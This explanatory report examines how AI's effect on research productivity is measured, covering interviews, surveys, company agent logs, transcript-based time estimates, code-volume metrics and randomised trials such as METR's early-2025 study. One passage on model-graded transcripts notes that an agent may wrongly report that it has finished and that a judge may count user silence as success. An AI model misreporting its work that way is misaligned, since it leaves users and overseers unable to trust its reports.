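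### What interviews add

Researchers have used interviews to learn what a single productivity multiple can't show: why AI raises productivity and what might stop the gain from growing. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, held before agents were very useful. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description. Two others expected only modest help, and one of these considered a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between.

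The two optimists were too cautious about timing. Twenty months later, agents were writing the code and running the experiments in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project. All eight also expected automation to concentrate on writing and debugging code, and much less on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. That prediction has held up better, though the agents in the Anthropic project proposed their own methods.

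Owen's interviews also help explain why hours saved are a poor measure. Researchers spent much less time choosing directions and thinking up ideas than coding and debugging, yet those choices and ideas largely determined whether a project succeeded. An AI that handled half of a researcher's hours might therefore contribute much less than half of the progress, or it might contribute more if slow engineering was delaying the project. Some interviewees also thought researchers needed to know the details of their code, so handing it over would have a drawback even if the agent made no mistakes.

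The interviewees also disagreed about how to measure all this. The two most optimistic wanted tests of what agents could do alone, while the two most pessimistic were the keenest on measuring how productive researchers are when they use AI. These preferences depend on whether people expect AI to replace a job or remain a tool.

Anthropic interviewed 53 respondents to its 2025 survey, who explained how they chose what to give Claude. They delegated work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring, and tended to keep tasks that excited them. One described a "cold start problem" in which he knew so much about his team's code that explaining it to Claude could take longer than doing the job himself. Better models might not solve this problem unless they can also learn what the team knows. A survey question about last week's output would not capture this reason for not using Claude.

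Several interviewees also worried that they were gradually losing the coding skills they needed to check Claude's work. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. If people lose that experience by delegating, they could make more mistakes later, despite the gains they report now. Some engineers had begun doing occasional tasks without AI to stay in practice.

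Interviews can identify a cause that others could then measure, such as the time people spend explaining a codebase, which is more useful than another estimate of the total. They are no better than surveys at showing how common something is. Owen spoke to eight people, and Anthropic interviewed the first 53 employees to respond.

### Are surveys worth running?

METR still considers surveys useful, despite the problems it found with its own, because benchmarks leave out most of what researchers and engineers do, and trials are slow and expensive. Redwood Research goes further, arguing in an essay that the views of staff, managers and leaders, if collected properly, are among the best evidence available on how much AI speeds up work at an AI company, especially for models the public can't use.

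The record so far suggests that survey answers are too high. METR notes that surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments. Part of the difference comes from timing, since most of the relevant experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later and asked about better models. METR knows of only one study that measured both self-reported and actual effects for the same people and tasks, its own early-2025 trial. Participants in that trial overestimated AI's effect by 40 percentage points, but they were only 16 programmers using older tools, so it is difficult to say how much to subtract from a survey result in 2026.

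A constant exaggeration in survey answers would not distort the trend, just as a constant error in METR's task timings would not. But the size of the error probably changes over time, because people forget what their work was like before AI and take on tasks they have never done by hand. Their estimates could therefore rise because the tools improved or because they remember their earlier work less accurately.

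METR mainly recommends that AI companies ask about value and define it carefully. It also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, because they already have to judge whether AI is worth what the company spends on it. Managers can compare several people's work over time and have less reason to overestimate any one person's skill with agents. They may still be impressed by the amount of code, and at an AI company they have the same stake in the product as everyone else.

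In its essay, Redwood Research says it would rather have the opinions of employees who understand the various definitions of uplift and are interested in forecasting, even if they don't represent the company as a whole. These employees are less likely to misread the question, but people who forecast AI progress in their spare time probably have firm views on how fast it is going, which may affect their answers. Redwood also wants companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it. Ideally, an outside organisation would run the same survey at every lab, which would at least make the numbers comparable.

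METR would also like to repeat its own survey inside the major AI companies, with a shorter questionnaire because many people complained of fatigue. It suggests asking employers what they would need to be paid to give up AI, and asking workers the same about other tools. Without a comparison to other tools, 29% of a month's salary is hard to interpret, because people might give the same figure for email. METR would actually take AI away from some participants for a month, to give everyone a reason to answer seriously.

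METR also wants to survey the same people again. In March 2027, it could compare their new estimates with the 2.5x they predicted and ask them again about March 2026. If people who said 2x in March 2026 remember it as 1.5x a year later, any growth calculated from their recollections will be too high.

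## Company usage records and agent transcripts

A company can study how its staff use AI without asking them, because it already logs most of what its agents do. The stored record of a session, called a transcript, contains the person's instructions, the agent's actions and the code it wrote. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes about 50 of those to human reviewers.

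Some of the measures that companies draw from these logs are closer to research output than others. Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and running time measure only how much people use the agents. Counts of code and experiments measure what the agents help produce. The number of tasks that agents complete and the share of the work they lead are closer to research output, but measuring them requires judging whether a task succeeded or who led it. With this many transcripts, another AI model nearly always makes that judgment.

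### Running time and spending

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

Kahn (2026), in the Fortune report *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 3.1 ratio as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked. But the ratio counts agents' running time, which is an input, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bug and never fixes it still adds a full agent-workday. The ratio could also understate agents' contribution, because they are often several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

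At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. In a group of 100 researchers, the ten heaviest users would together use at least $70,000 a day, while the fifty lightest would use about $30,000 at most. If running time is spread as unevenly, the 3.1 average is mostly due to a small group running many agents. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

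OpenAI sorted the agents' output tokens by the phases of research in Epoch's task list. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and monitoring of training runs also increased notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share.

That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but token counts are weak evidence for that claim. A decision to scale up a training recipe fits in one sentence, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it.

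### Why code volume overstates productivity

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. In a securities filing that October, the company said Claude accounted for over 90% of its code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

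The 80% figure includes only lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The remainder included code from other software and some of Claude's code that Anthropic had failed to trace, so people had written less than 20%. Better tracing could explain part of the later rise. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure speed. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, have written nearly all machine code for decades, but that share doesn't show how productive programmers are.

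Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The October filing put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic says the 8x figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

One reason is that code written with AI tends to be longer. Kwa looked at ten programmers from METR's early-2025 trial who had done some tasks with AI and some without. They added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. The tools were older and the sample was small, so this is only a rough guide to verbosity at Anthropic in 2026.

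AI-written code can also be less valuable than code people would write by hand. For example, people at METR have used agents to build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. They would not have written either by hand. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, so even eight times as much good code would not produce eight times as much research.

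Kwa estimated how much an eightfold rise in code would increase a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Under the square-root rule that METR uses to illustrate value uplift, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to other work, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

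This stability is a mathematical coincidence that holds for increases close to 7.4x. The bottom row of this table applies Kwa's formulas to the later figure:

| Code merged per person | Code is a poor substitute for other work | Square-root rule | Code is a good substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 2.7x | 2.8x | 2.9x |
| 45x | 3.7x | 6.7x | 12.2x |

So the 45x figure is much harder to interpret, even before correcting for verbosity. The code is also probably not the same kind as before. A researcher who used to code for half the day can at most double her coding time, so to merge 45 times as much code she would have to produce at least 22 times as much per hour. Nobody can read code 22 times faster, so she would have to merge most of it without reading it closely.

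Given the 8x increase in Anthropic's code, Kwa considers 2.5x a reasonable central estimate of the gain from coding agents, though others at METR disagree. If the code had become 1.83 times as verbose, the middle of the range from the trial, the real increase would be 4.4x and the gain about 2x. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when the measured increase was 2.5x.

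Open-source projects show a smaller rise. Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor to AI projects on GitHub submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, or 2.8 times as much. Anthropic's engineers have stronger models and larger budgets, which could explain much of the difference. The two figures also cover different people. The open-source figure excludes anyone who was inactive in any of the four quarters studied, while Anthropic's is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's average therefore changes when people who rarely code start contributing a little or stop altogether, even if its regular programmers' work stays the same.

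### Experiments and requests for help

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output than lines of code, since researchers usually run experiments to find something out. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. A researcher who gets three times as many chips can run three times as many experiments of the same size without any help from AI.

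A quick check on a small model also counts the same as a major test on the company's best one. In early August, OpenAI introduced security restrictions on its strongest models. The following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on those models fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of the work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Experiments per person could therefore reach a record in the same month that work on the strongest models shrank.

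OpenAI researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and the company knows of no other channel staffed by people where those questions have moved. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. This is better evidence of time saved than a token count, because colleagues had spent time answering those questions. More reliable infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions, though researchers are running more experiments, which would normally increase it.

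### Tasks completed

Counting finished tasks, like counting code, gives trivial and important work equal weight. In an example from Anthropic, a developer uses Claude in one day to make nine minor documentation updates and one critical change to infrastructure. Companies therefore sort tasks by difficulty and measure how often the agent succeeds at each level.

Anthropic uses a separate copy of Claude to check whether the agent in each session clearly succeeded without needing corrections. The company sorts tasks into four levels, from trivial to open-ended. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Over the past year, staff have also corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often.

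OpenAI's classifier, also an AI model, found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. It sorts tasks by how long they would take a person, and leaves out those whose outcome it can't establish. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. (Kahn's report describes these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours, which would usually be much longer tasks.)

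An intervention could be a one-line hint or an afternoon of debugging, so this figure does not measure how much human time the tasks took. But it does show that agents often needed help with tasks of about a working day, even when they succeeded. OpenAI counts a task that an agent finishes after one correction as a success, while Anthropic counts it as a failure, so their success rates are not comparable.

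Both companies' rates also depend on which tasks people choose to give the models. A researcher who has learned which tasks Claude does badly will stop giving it those, and the success rate will rise without any change in the model. If a new model leads her to try harder tasks, the rate may fall even though she gets more done. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations.

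A fall in corrections could mean either that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that staff have stopped looking for them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that intervention rates do not show whether a person understood the code or only noticed that the output was wrong. In their open-source projects, human reviewers left about half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024.

### How Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of the work

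In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of automation across its whole research operation, to give the public a way to follow AI development inside the labs. The estimate uses Epoch's automation scale, on which AI "leads" a task at level 4.

According to IT之家, Anthropic made the estimate by sampling internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and listing about 15,000 tasks involved in developing its models. It grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned a level from 0 to 5.

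By August, Claude led 26% of the work (level 4), and more than 90% was at level 3 (AI does large pieces under close direction) or higher. None had reached level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3, where a modest improvement in the model could move many tasks up to level 4 at once. This may partly explain why the share Claude led rose so fast, from under 1% in February, so the rise need not reflect an equally sudden change in how much Claude can do.

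The task list also describes the work as of July, after AI had already changed it. It probably includes tasks that people took on only because Claude could do them, and Claude is likely to lead a larger share of those. A list from 2024 might well show Claude leading a lower share of tasks, for the same reason that an old task list gives a lower speed uplift.

Even so, the estimate is more informative than the share of code written by AI. It covers choosing experiments and interpreting results as well as programming, and it distinguishes an agent that types what an engineer tells it to from one that works out the steps itself. But it does not measure time, and an engineer who lets Claude lead may spend the day supervising it and finish no sooner.

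### METR's transcript method

Amy Deng of METR used transcripts to estimate time savings directly, as a cheaper alternative to a trial. She collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions from January 2026 by seven of METR's technical staff, and calculated a ratio for each person on each day:

time savings factor = estimated hours without AI ÷ hours spent working with AI

To estimate how many hours the work would have taken without AI, GPT-4o first shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions, but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then used the shortened version to identify which of the user's requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced software engineer who already knew the project would have needed to produce those results by hand. Deng told it to leave out failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

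To measure hours with AI, Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message, but only once if several sessions were open. An engineer who types messages in twelve windows in a day has therefore worked two hours by this measure, whether she is running one agent or four. If GPT-5 estimates that her successful output would take nine hours by hand, her factor for the day is 4.5x.

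The windows can overstate or understate the time a person spends. A message that takes twenty seconds to type counts as ten minutes, and half an hour spent reading the agent's code without sending a message counts as nothing.

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x. The person with the highest factor averaged 2.3 main agents running at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. Deng thinks running agents in parallel may greatly increase the time saved. However, the data don't establish that it caused the difference, and the extra tasks may be less valuable.

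To check GPT-5's estimates, Deng compared them with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken by hand, and one estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and project issues. GPT-5 was usually within a factor of two or three of the human estimate. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, so GPT-5 was fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. But doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged, and GPT-5 gave longer times than people in most of the 34 cases.

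The human estimates are also guesses, since nobody repeated the work without AI. Deng did not separately check whether GPT-5 correctly distinguished successful requests from failed ones, and GPT-5 tended to count a request as successful when the user left the session without complaining. It also assessed each session separately, so it could count the same work twice if someone undid an agent's work the next day or started again from scratch.

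Deng calls the results a soft upper bound on how much more productive the seven people were. Besides GPT-5's long estimates, her reasons include:

- The staff are specialists, who would do their own tasks faster than the typical experienced engineer GPT-5 had in mind.
- People use AI for work they would otherwise skip. In the eight sessions that one person estimated, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.
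- The transcripts leave out everything people do without Claude Code, where they may have saved little or no time.

Together, these corrections greatly reduce the estimated gain. Suppose a researcher works with an agent for four hours a day and her factor is 6x, meaning GPT-5 estimates that the output would take 24 hours by hand. If its estimates are 50% too long, the true figure is 16 hours. If she would never have done 47% of that work by hand, and that part is worth almost nothing, about 8.5 hours remain. Adding the four hours she works without AI gives 12.5 hours of useful work in an eight-hour day, a gain of about 1.6x.

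The bound is soft because AI might help someone even more outside Claude Code, for example through a chatbot, but Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people. She also asked several of them to estimate their own savings for a few days, and all their estimates were below the figures from their transcripts. This is a useful check because people have more often overestimated than underestimated how much AI helps them.

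### Epoch's estimate from public code

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. This is evidence about ordinary software work, though it comes from engineers who build AI tools and presumably use them heavily. Epoch took 7,524 merged code changes from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors. Three AI models from different companies estimated how long each change would take an experienced engineer by hand, and Epoch used the median estimate. It then added up each contributor's hours for each day, dividing a change's hours evenly among the days when the work took more than one.

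Public code does not show how long anyone worked, so Epoch could not calculate a time savings factor. Instead, it counted the days on which a person's output would have taken more than 24 hours to produce by hand.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more by hand | 24 hours or more by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
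| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch's headline comparison uses the first row as its baseline, where 2% amounts to two days. The second half of 2025 is a better baseline, and the rise from it is steeper, from about 1% to 8%. Most of the increase came in early 2026, when code per person at Anthropic was also growing fast.

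The level of the estimates is much less certain than the trend. The three models ranked the changes by size in a very similar order, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates are double the true figure, the days estimated at 24 hours of work contained only 12, which a determined engineer could do by hand. If they are half the true figure, a quarter of all days in the latest period contained more work than anyone could do alone. Giving the models more time to think, or access to the full code, barely changed their answers on a sample of 20, so hasty reading alone does not explain the gap between their estimates.

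The project had accepted every change in Epoch's data, so Epoch, unlike METR, didn't have to guess which ones succeeded. But the project began in April 2025, when coding agents already existed, so the data don't cover any period before them. The number of contributor-days also grew eightfold, and some of the rise could come from new contributors who work differently. Like METR, Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

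### Real behaviour without a comparison

Records show what people did, whereas surveys rely on what people remember. Records also cover thousands of sessions instead of a hundred or so volunteers, and they continue from day to day, which allowed OpenAI to date when its agents' running time overtook human working hours.

A trend in these records is reliable only if the measurement stays the same. If a company replaces the model that scores its transcripts with a newer one, success rates may change for that reason alone, unless it also rescores the old transcripts. OpenAI warns that its figures cover most but not all agent use because its tools change quickly.

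The lack of a comparison group is harder to fix. The logs contain almost no work done without AI, so what would have happened without it has to be estimated by a model or from past work. A frontier lab also had fewer chips, weaker models and different staff in the past. Deng suggests testing the transcript method against a randomised trial, which would show how far its estimates are from the real effect.

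Using models to grade models is also risky because the agent and the judge may miss the same mistakes. Deng instructed GPT-5 to treat a request as successful if the user moved on without complaint. This is reasonable when users read the code, but users who don't may believe an agent that wrongly reports it has finished, and the judge may then count their silence as approval. Epoch used models from three companies, which protects against the quirks of any one model but not against errors they all share.

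Outsiders also see only what the companies choose to publish. OpenAI reports agent running time and Anthropic reports code per engineer, so nobody can compare the two companies on either measure. OpenAI argues that companies, including itself, should have to track their progress publicly. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, it could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the public still can't check the evidence.

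The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out important detail about the speed-up from AI, which it described as significant but less than a doubling. METR also read a private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

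## Randomised trials of work with and without AI

A randomised trial measures how long work takes without AI, whereas people relying on company records have to estimate it. Researchers collect a set of tasks, randomly choose which ones people may use AI for, time all the tasks and compare the two groups.

Randomised trials assign tasks by chance because people don't choose at random when to use AI. Suppose a researcher gives her agent the simple jobs, which take an hour each, and keeps the difficult ones, which take three. AI would appear to make work three times faster even if it made no difference. A coin flip would split simple and difficult jobs roughly evenly between the AI and non-AI groups, along with everything else that affects how long a job takes, including things nobody thought to record. With enough tasks, a large difference between the groups is very unlikely to come from anything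 but the AI.

People do each task only once, either with AI or without it, so a trial can estimate AI's average effect but not its effect on any one task. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, a critique of METR's early-2025 trial, compares this to turning over a random half of the face-down playing cards on a table. The share of red cards among those turned over is a reasonable estimate of the share among the rest. Similarly, the tasks people do without AI show roughly how long the others would have taken without it.

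### From set exercises to real work

The first trials of AI coding tools gave everyone the same exercise. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a basic web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished 56% faster. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and found that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. A set exercise allows a clean comparison, but it requires little knowledge of an existing project, and models learned from a lot of code similar to a web server's.

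Other trials counted what people produced in their real work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews field experiments in which programmers with Copilot completed 12.9–21.8% more pull requests (proposed code changes) per week at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% more at Accenture. Such counts can rise without any gain in productivity, for example if people split one change into two.

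METR's trial timed programmers on real tasks from their own projects, a measure that was harder to inflate. The programmers had to describe each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it.

### How METR ran the trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their project for an average of five years. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

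Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When it was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help; otherwise, they couldn't use any generative AI.

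The programmers did the tasks in whatever order they liked, usually recording their screens, and submitted the code to their project for the usual review. They reported the time they spent before the review and the time they spent afterwards on changes the reviewer wanted. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

For most tasks where AI was allowed, they used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best tools available in February and March 2025, when most of the work took place.

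A simple comparison of average times would show that tasks took 34% longer with AI. But by chance, the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder. The programmers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 minutes for the other group. METR corrected for this with a regression:

log(time taken) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + noise

Here AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 if not. In effect, the formula compares tasks that looked equally long in advance. The proportional change in time is e^b − 1. METR estimated b at about 0.17, which means that tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

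### What the programmers believed

Before the tasks, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. When METR asked them again at the end of the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts, whom METR paid for accurate forecasts, were even further off. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the figures work out as follows:

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Time for a 100-minute task |
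|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The gap of about 40 percentage points is the 39-point difference between the last two rows (−20% and +19%). Measured from the programmers' forecast, the gap is 43 points. The tasks took about one and a half times as long as the programmers thought they had (119 minutes against 80).

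The programmers misjudged AI's overall effect, but they could tell long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings.

### Why the tasks took longer

METR had people label what programmers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds, and analysed the 84 hours that passed its checks. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead wrote prompts, waited for answers and checked the results. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%. They also spent somewhat more time idle.

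Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five:

- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex, and programmers reported that AI did worse in such code.
- The AI was unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an AI solution before throwing it away and writing the code himself.
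- The projects relied on unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that old data would still load.

The first of these helps explain how AI could slow people down. Programmers didn't have to use it, so if they had noticed it slowing them down, they could have stopped, and the average effect would have been close to zero at worst.

The evidence was unclear on ten other explanations and against the last six. For example, the programmers were not using outdated models, and only three of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks showed anyone using AI. The trial randomised access to AI, but not task familiarity or project size, so the evidence for what caused the slowdown is much weaker than the evidence that it happened. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on causes speculative. Lobentanzer is more definite and says the slowdown occurred because checking and fixing the code took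 programmers more time than they saved by generating it. That is plausible, but the recordings don't establish it.

### Sixteen programmers

The trial's most obvious weakness is that it had only 16 programmers. Tasks by the same programmer tend to resemble each other, so their 246 tasks contain less information than one task each from 246 people would. Becker and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for this. Most barely changed the interval, but one that treated the programmers as a random sample widened it somewhat. Since the original interval began at only 2%, a wider one could easily include zero. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence against the 24% saving the programmers expected, and weaker evidence that AI slowed them down.

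Recht objects that the interval depends on a model that can't be quite right. The programmers chose the order of their tasks, so they could have done the no-AI tasks while they were fresh and the AI tasks when they were tired. They could also have improved with the new tool. One task could then affect the time for the next, which random assignment does not prevent. METR heard no reports of people ordering their work in this way, but acknowledges that it couldn't see their whole working day.

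Recht also points out that METR's model assumes the same proportional effect for everyone. This matters less, because random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the average effect when the effect varies between people. Recht would prefer to report only the average times for each group, but that gives the 34% slowdown, larger than METR's figure. METR has since published the data, as he asked.

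It is hard to tell whether AI affected some programmers differently from others. METR estimated that AI slowed down three-quarters of them and sped up the rest, but the apparent speedups may be due to chance. Each programmer did only about 15 tasks, so an individual estimate has an error roughly four times as large as the overall one. With that much noise, about 30% of the programmers would appear to have gained from AI even if it really slowed everyone by 19%. The trial therefore can't show that AI sped up any particular person, although it doesn't rule that out.

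### Familiar code and an unfamiliar tool

The programmers were experts in their own projects, and AI may help such experts least. It slowed them down more on kinds of task they had often done before. One programmer, using a feature of the version-control software Git for the first time, thought AI had saved him three hours. Another wrote that on a specialised part of the code he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

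This limits where the result applies but doesn't make the measurement wrong. Becker and colleagues say the result is consistent with AI greatly speeding up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. That would help explain why earlier trials, which used set exercises, found large gains.

Willison objects instead that AI tools take much longer to master than people expect. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, so most of them may still have been learning it during the trial. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that earlier studies had found gains among people who had no more experience with their tools than these programmers had. More than 90% of the programmers had used chatbots before, and outside reviewers had considered prompting the main skill before METR had any results. The slowdown was similar when METR left out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks.

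Willison's best evidence was the one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who had been faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second programmer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that he had made a mistake on the form and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Including him lowers the estimated gain for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the question, and Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn.

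He also warns that people who rely on AI every day may become worse at working without it. A trial of such users would then find a larger gain from AI, partly because they had become slower at unaided work.

### Time and quality

The trial measured time, so it would miss any improvement in the work itself. Programmers who used AI to write more thorough tests, for example, could have taken longer but produced something better. The programmers in the trial wrote 47% more code per hour of expected task time with AI, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance in a trial of this size, and the code could also just be wordier.

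Becker and colleagues asked the programmers whether AI had led them to expand their tasks. Those who said yes were slowed down less than the others, whereas one would expect them to be slowed down more if bigger tasks explained the slowdown. The code went through the same review with or without AI. Programmers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when they had used AI and 9 minutes when they hadn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. So there is little sign that the AI-assisted work was better, although nobody graded it without knowing whether AI had been used.

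The programmers reported their own times, and someone who enjoyed working with AI might have recorded less time than they spent. METR compared the reported times with the length of the screen recordings. For tasks with both, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% when measured from the reported times.

A slower tool might still be worth using if it is less tiring. Some of the programmers said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Someone who ends the day with more energy might get more done over a week, which a trial that times single tasks would not detect.

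### What the slowdown means for AI research now

The 19% figure applies to AI tools from early 2025. The programmers worked on one task at a time and guided the AI closely, whereas many researchers now hand whole tasks to several agents at once. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that more reliable AI could speed up the same people in the same projects. METR has said that programmers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026. The raw results of its follow-up trial also suggest this, though they are unreliable.

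The trial also studied software maintenance. At least 40 of the 246 tasks came from machine-learning projects, including scikit-learn and GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models. But fixing a bug in such a library involves little of the work of choosing experiments or interpreting results. The trial still illustrates how a benchmark can mislead. METR had recently found that AI could complete tasks that take people an hour or two, about as long as the tasks in the trial. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution in some of the same projects, but they typically left out documentation or important tests.

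A smaller trial from June 2026 tested work that is closer to research. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five people reproduce results from 20 published papers in machine learning and social science. This is the kind of work CORE-Bench tests. Each person attempted ten papers, using OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 on five chosen at random. On the other five, they could search the web but not use generative AI.

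Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it. The true difference may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of those with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did everything after a person had started it. A session's length includes the time an agent spent working alone, so AI could have reduced the attention needed from people by even more.

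However, all five participants co-wrote the paper and knew when they were using AI. There were no verified answers to check the results against, so the trial shows that people finished sooner, but not that their answers were right. The machine-learning papers had all won awards, so their code may have been cleaner than most. Nadgir and colleagues also chose only papers whose code would run in under 45 minutes, while a frontier lab's experiments can run for much longer.

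The two trials' results are compatible because they tested different kinds of work. The programmers in METR's trial knew their code well and had to meet strict standards. The participants in the later trial had to get a stranger's code running and weren't asked to improve it. AI research includes both kinds of work, but neither trial shows how much of each.

### Whether people still misjudge the effect

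METR's finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them could hold even if AI now makes nearly everyone faster. METR (2025) considered giving this finding more prominence than the slowdown it measured, because the evidence for it was stronger. The interval around the measured effect came close to zero but stayed far from what the programmers believed. METR also thought such misjudgement was likely to appear in more settings than the exact slowdown.

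There are good reasons to expect this. The programmers had almost ideal conditions for judging how AI affected their speed. They did similar tasks with and without it within a few months, recorded their times and knew that METR was studying this effect. People who answer company surveys have much less evidence to judge from.

Research on other groups also suggests that impressions are unreliable. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 doctors who used AI to draft their notes. About 87% thought they were spending less time on notes, but their impressions were unrelated overall to the measured change.

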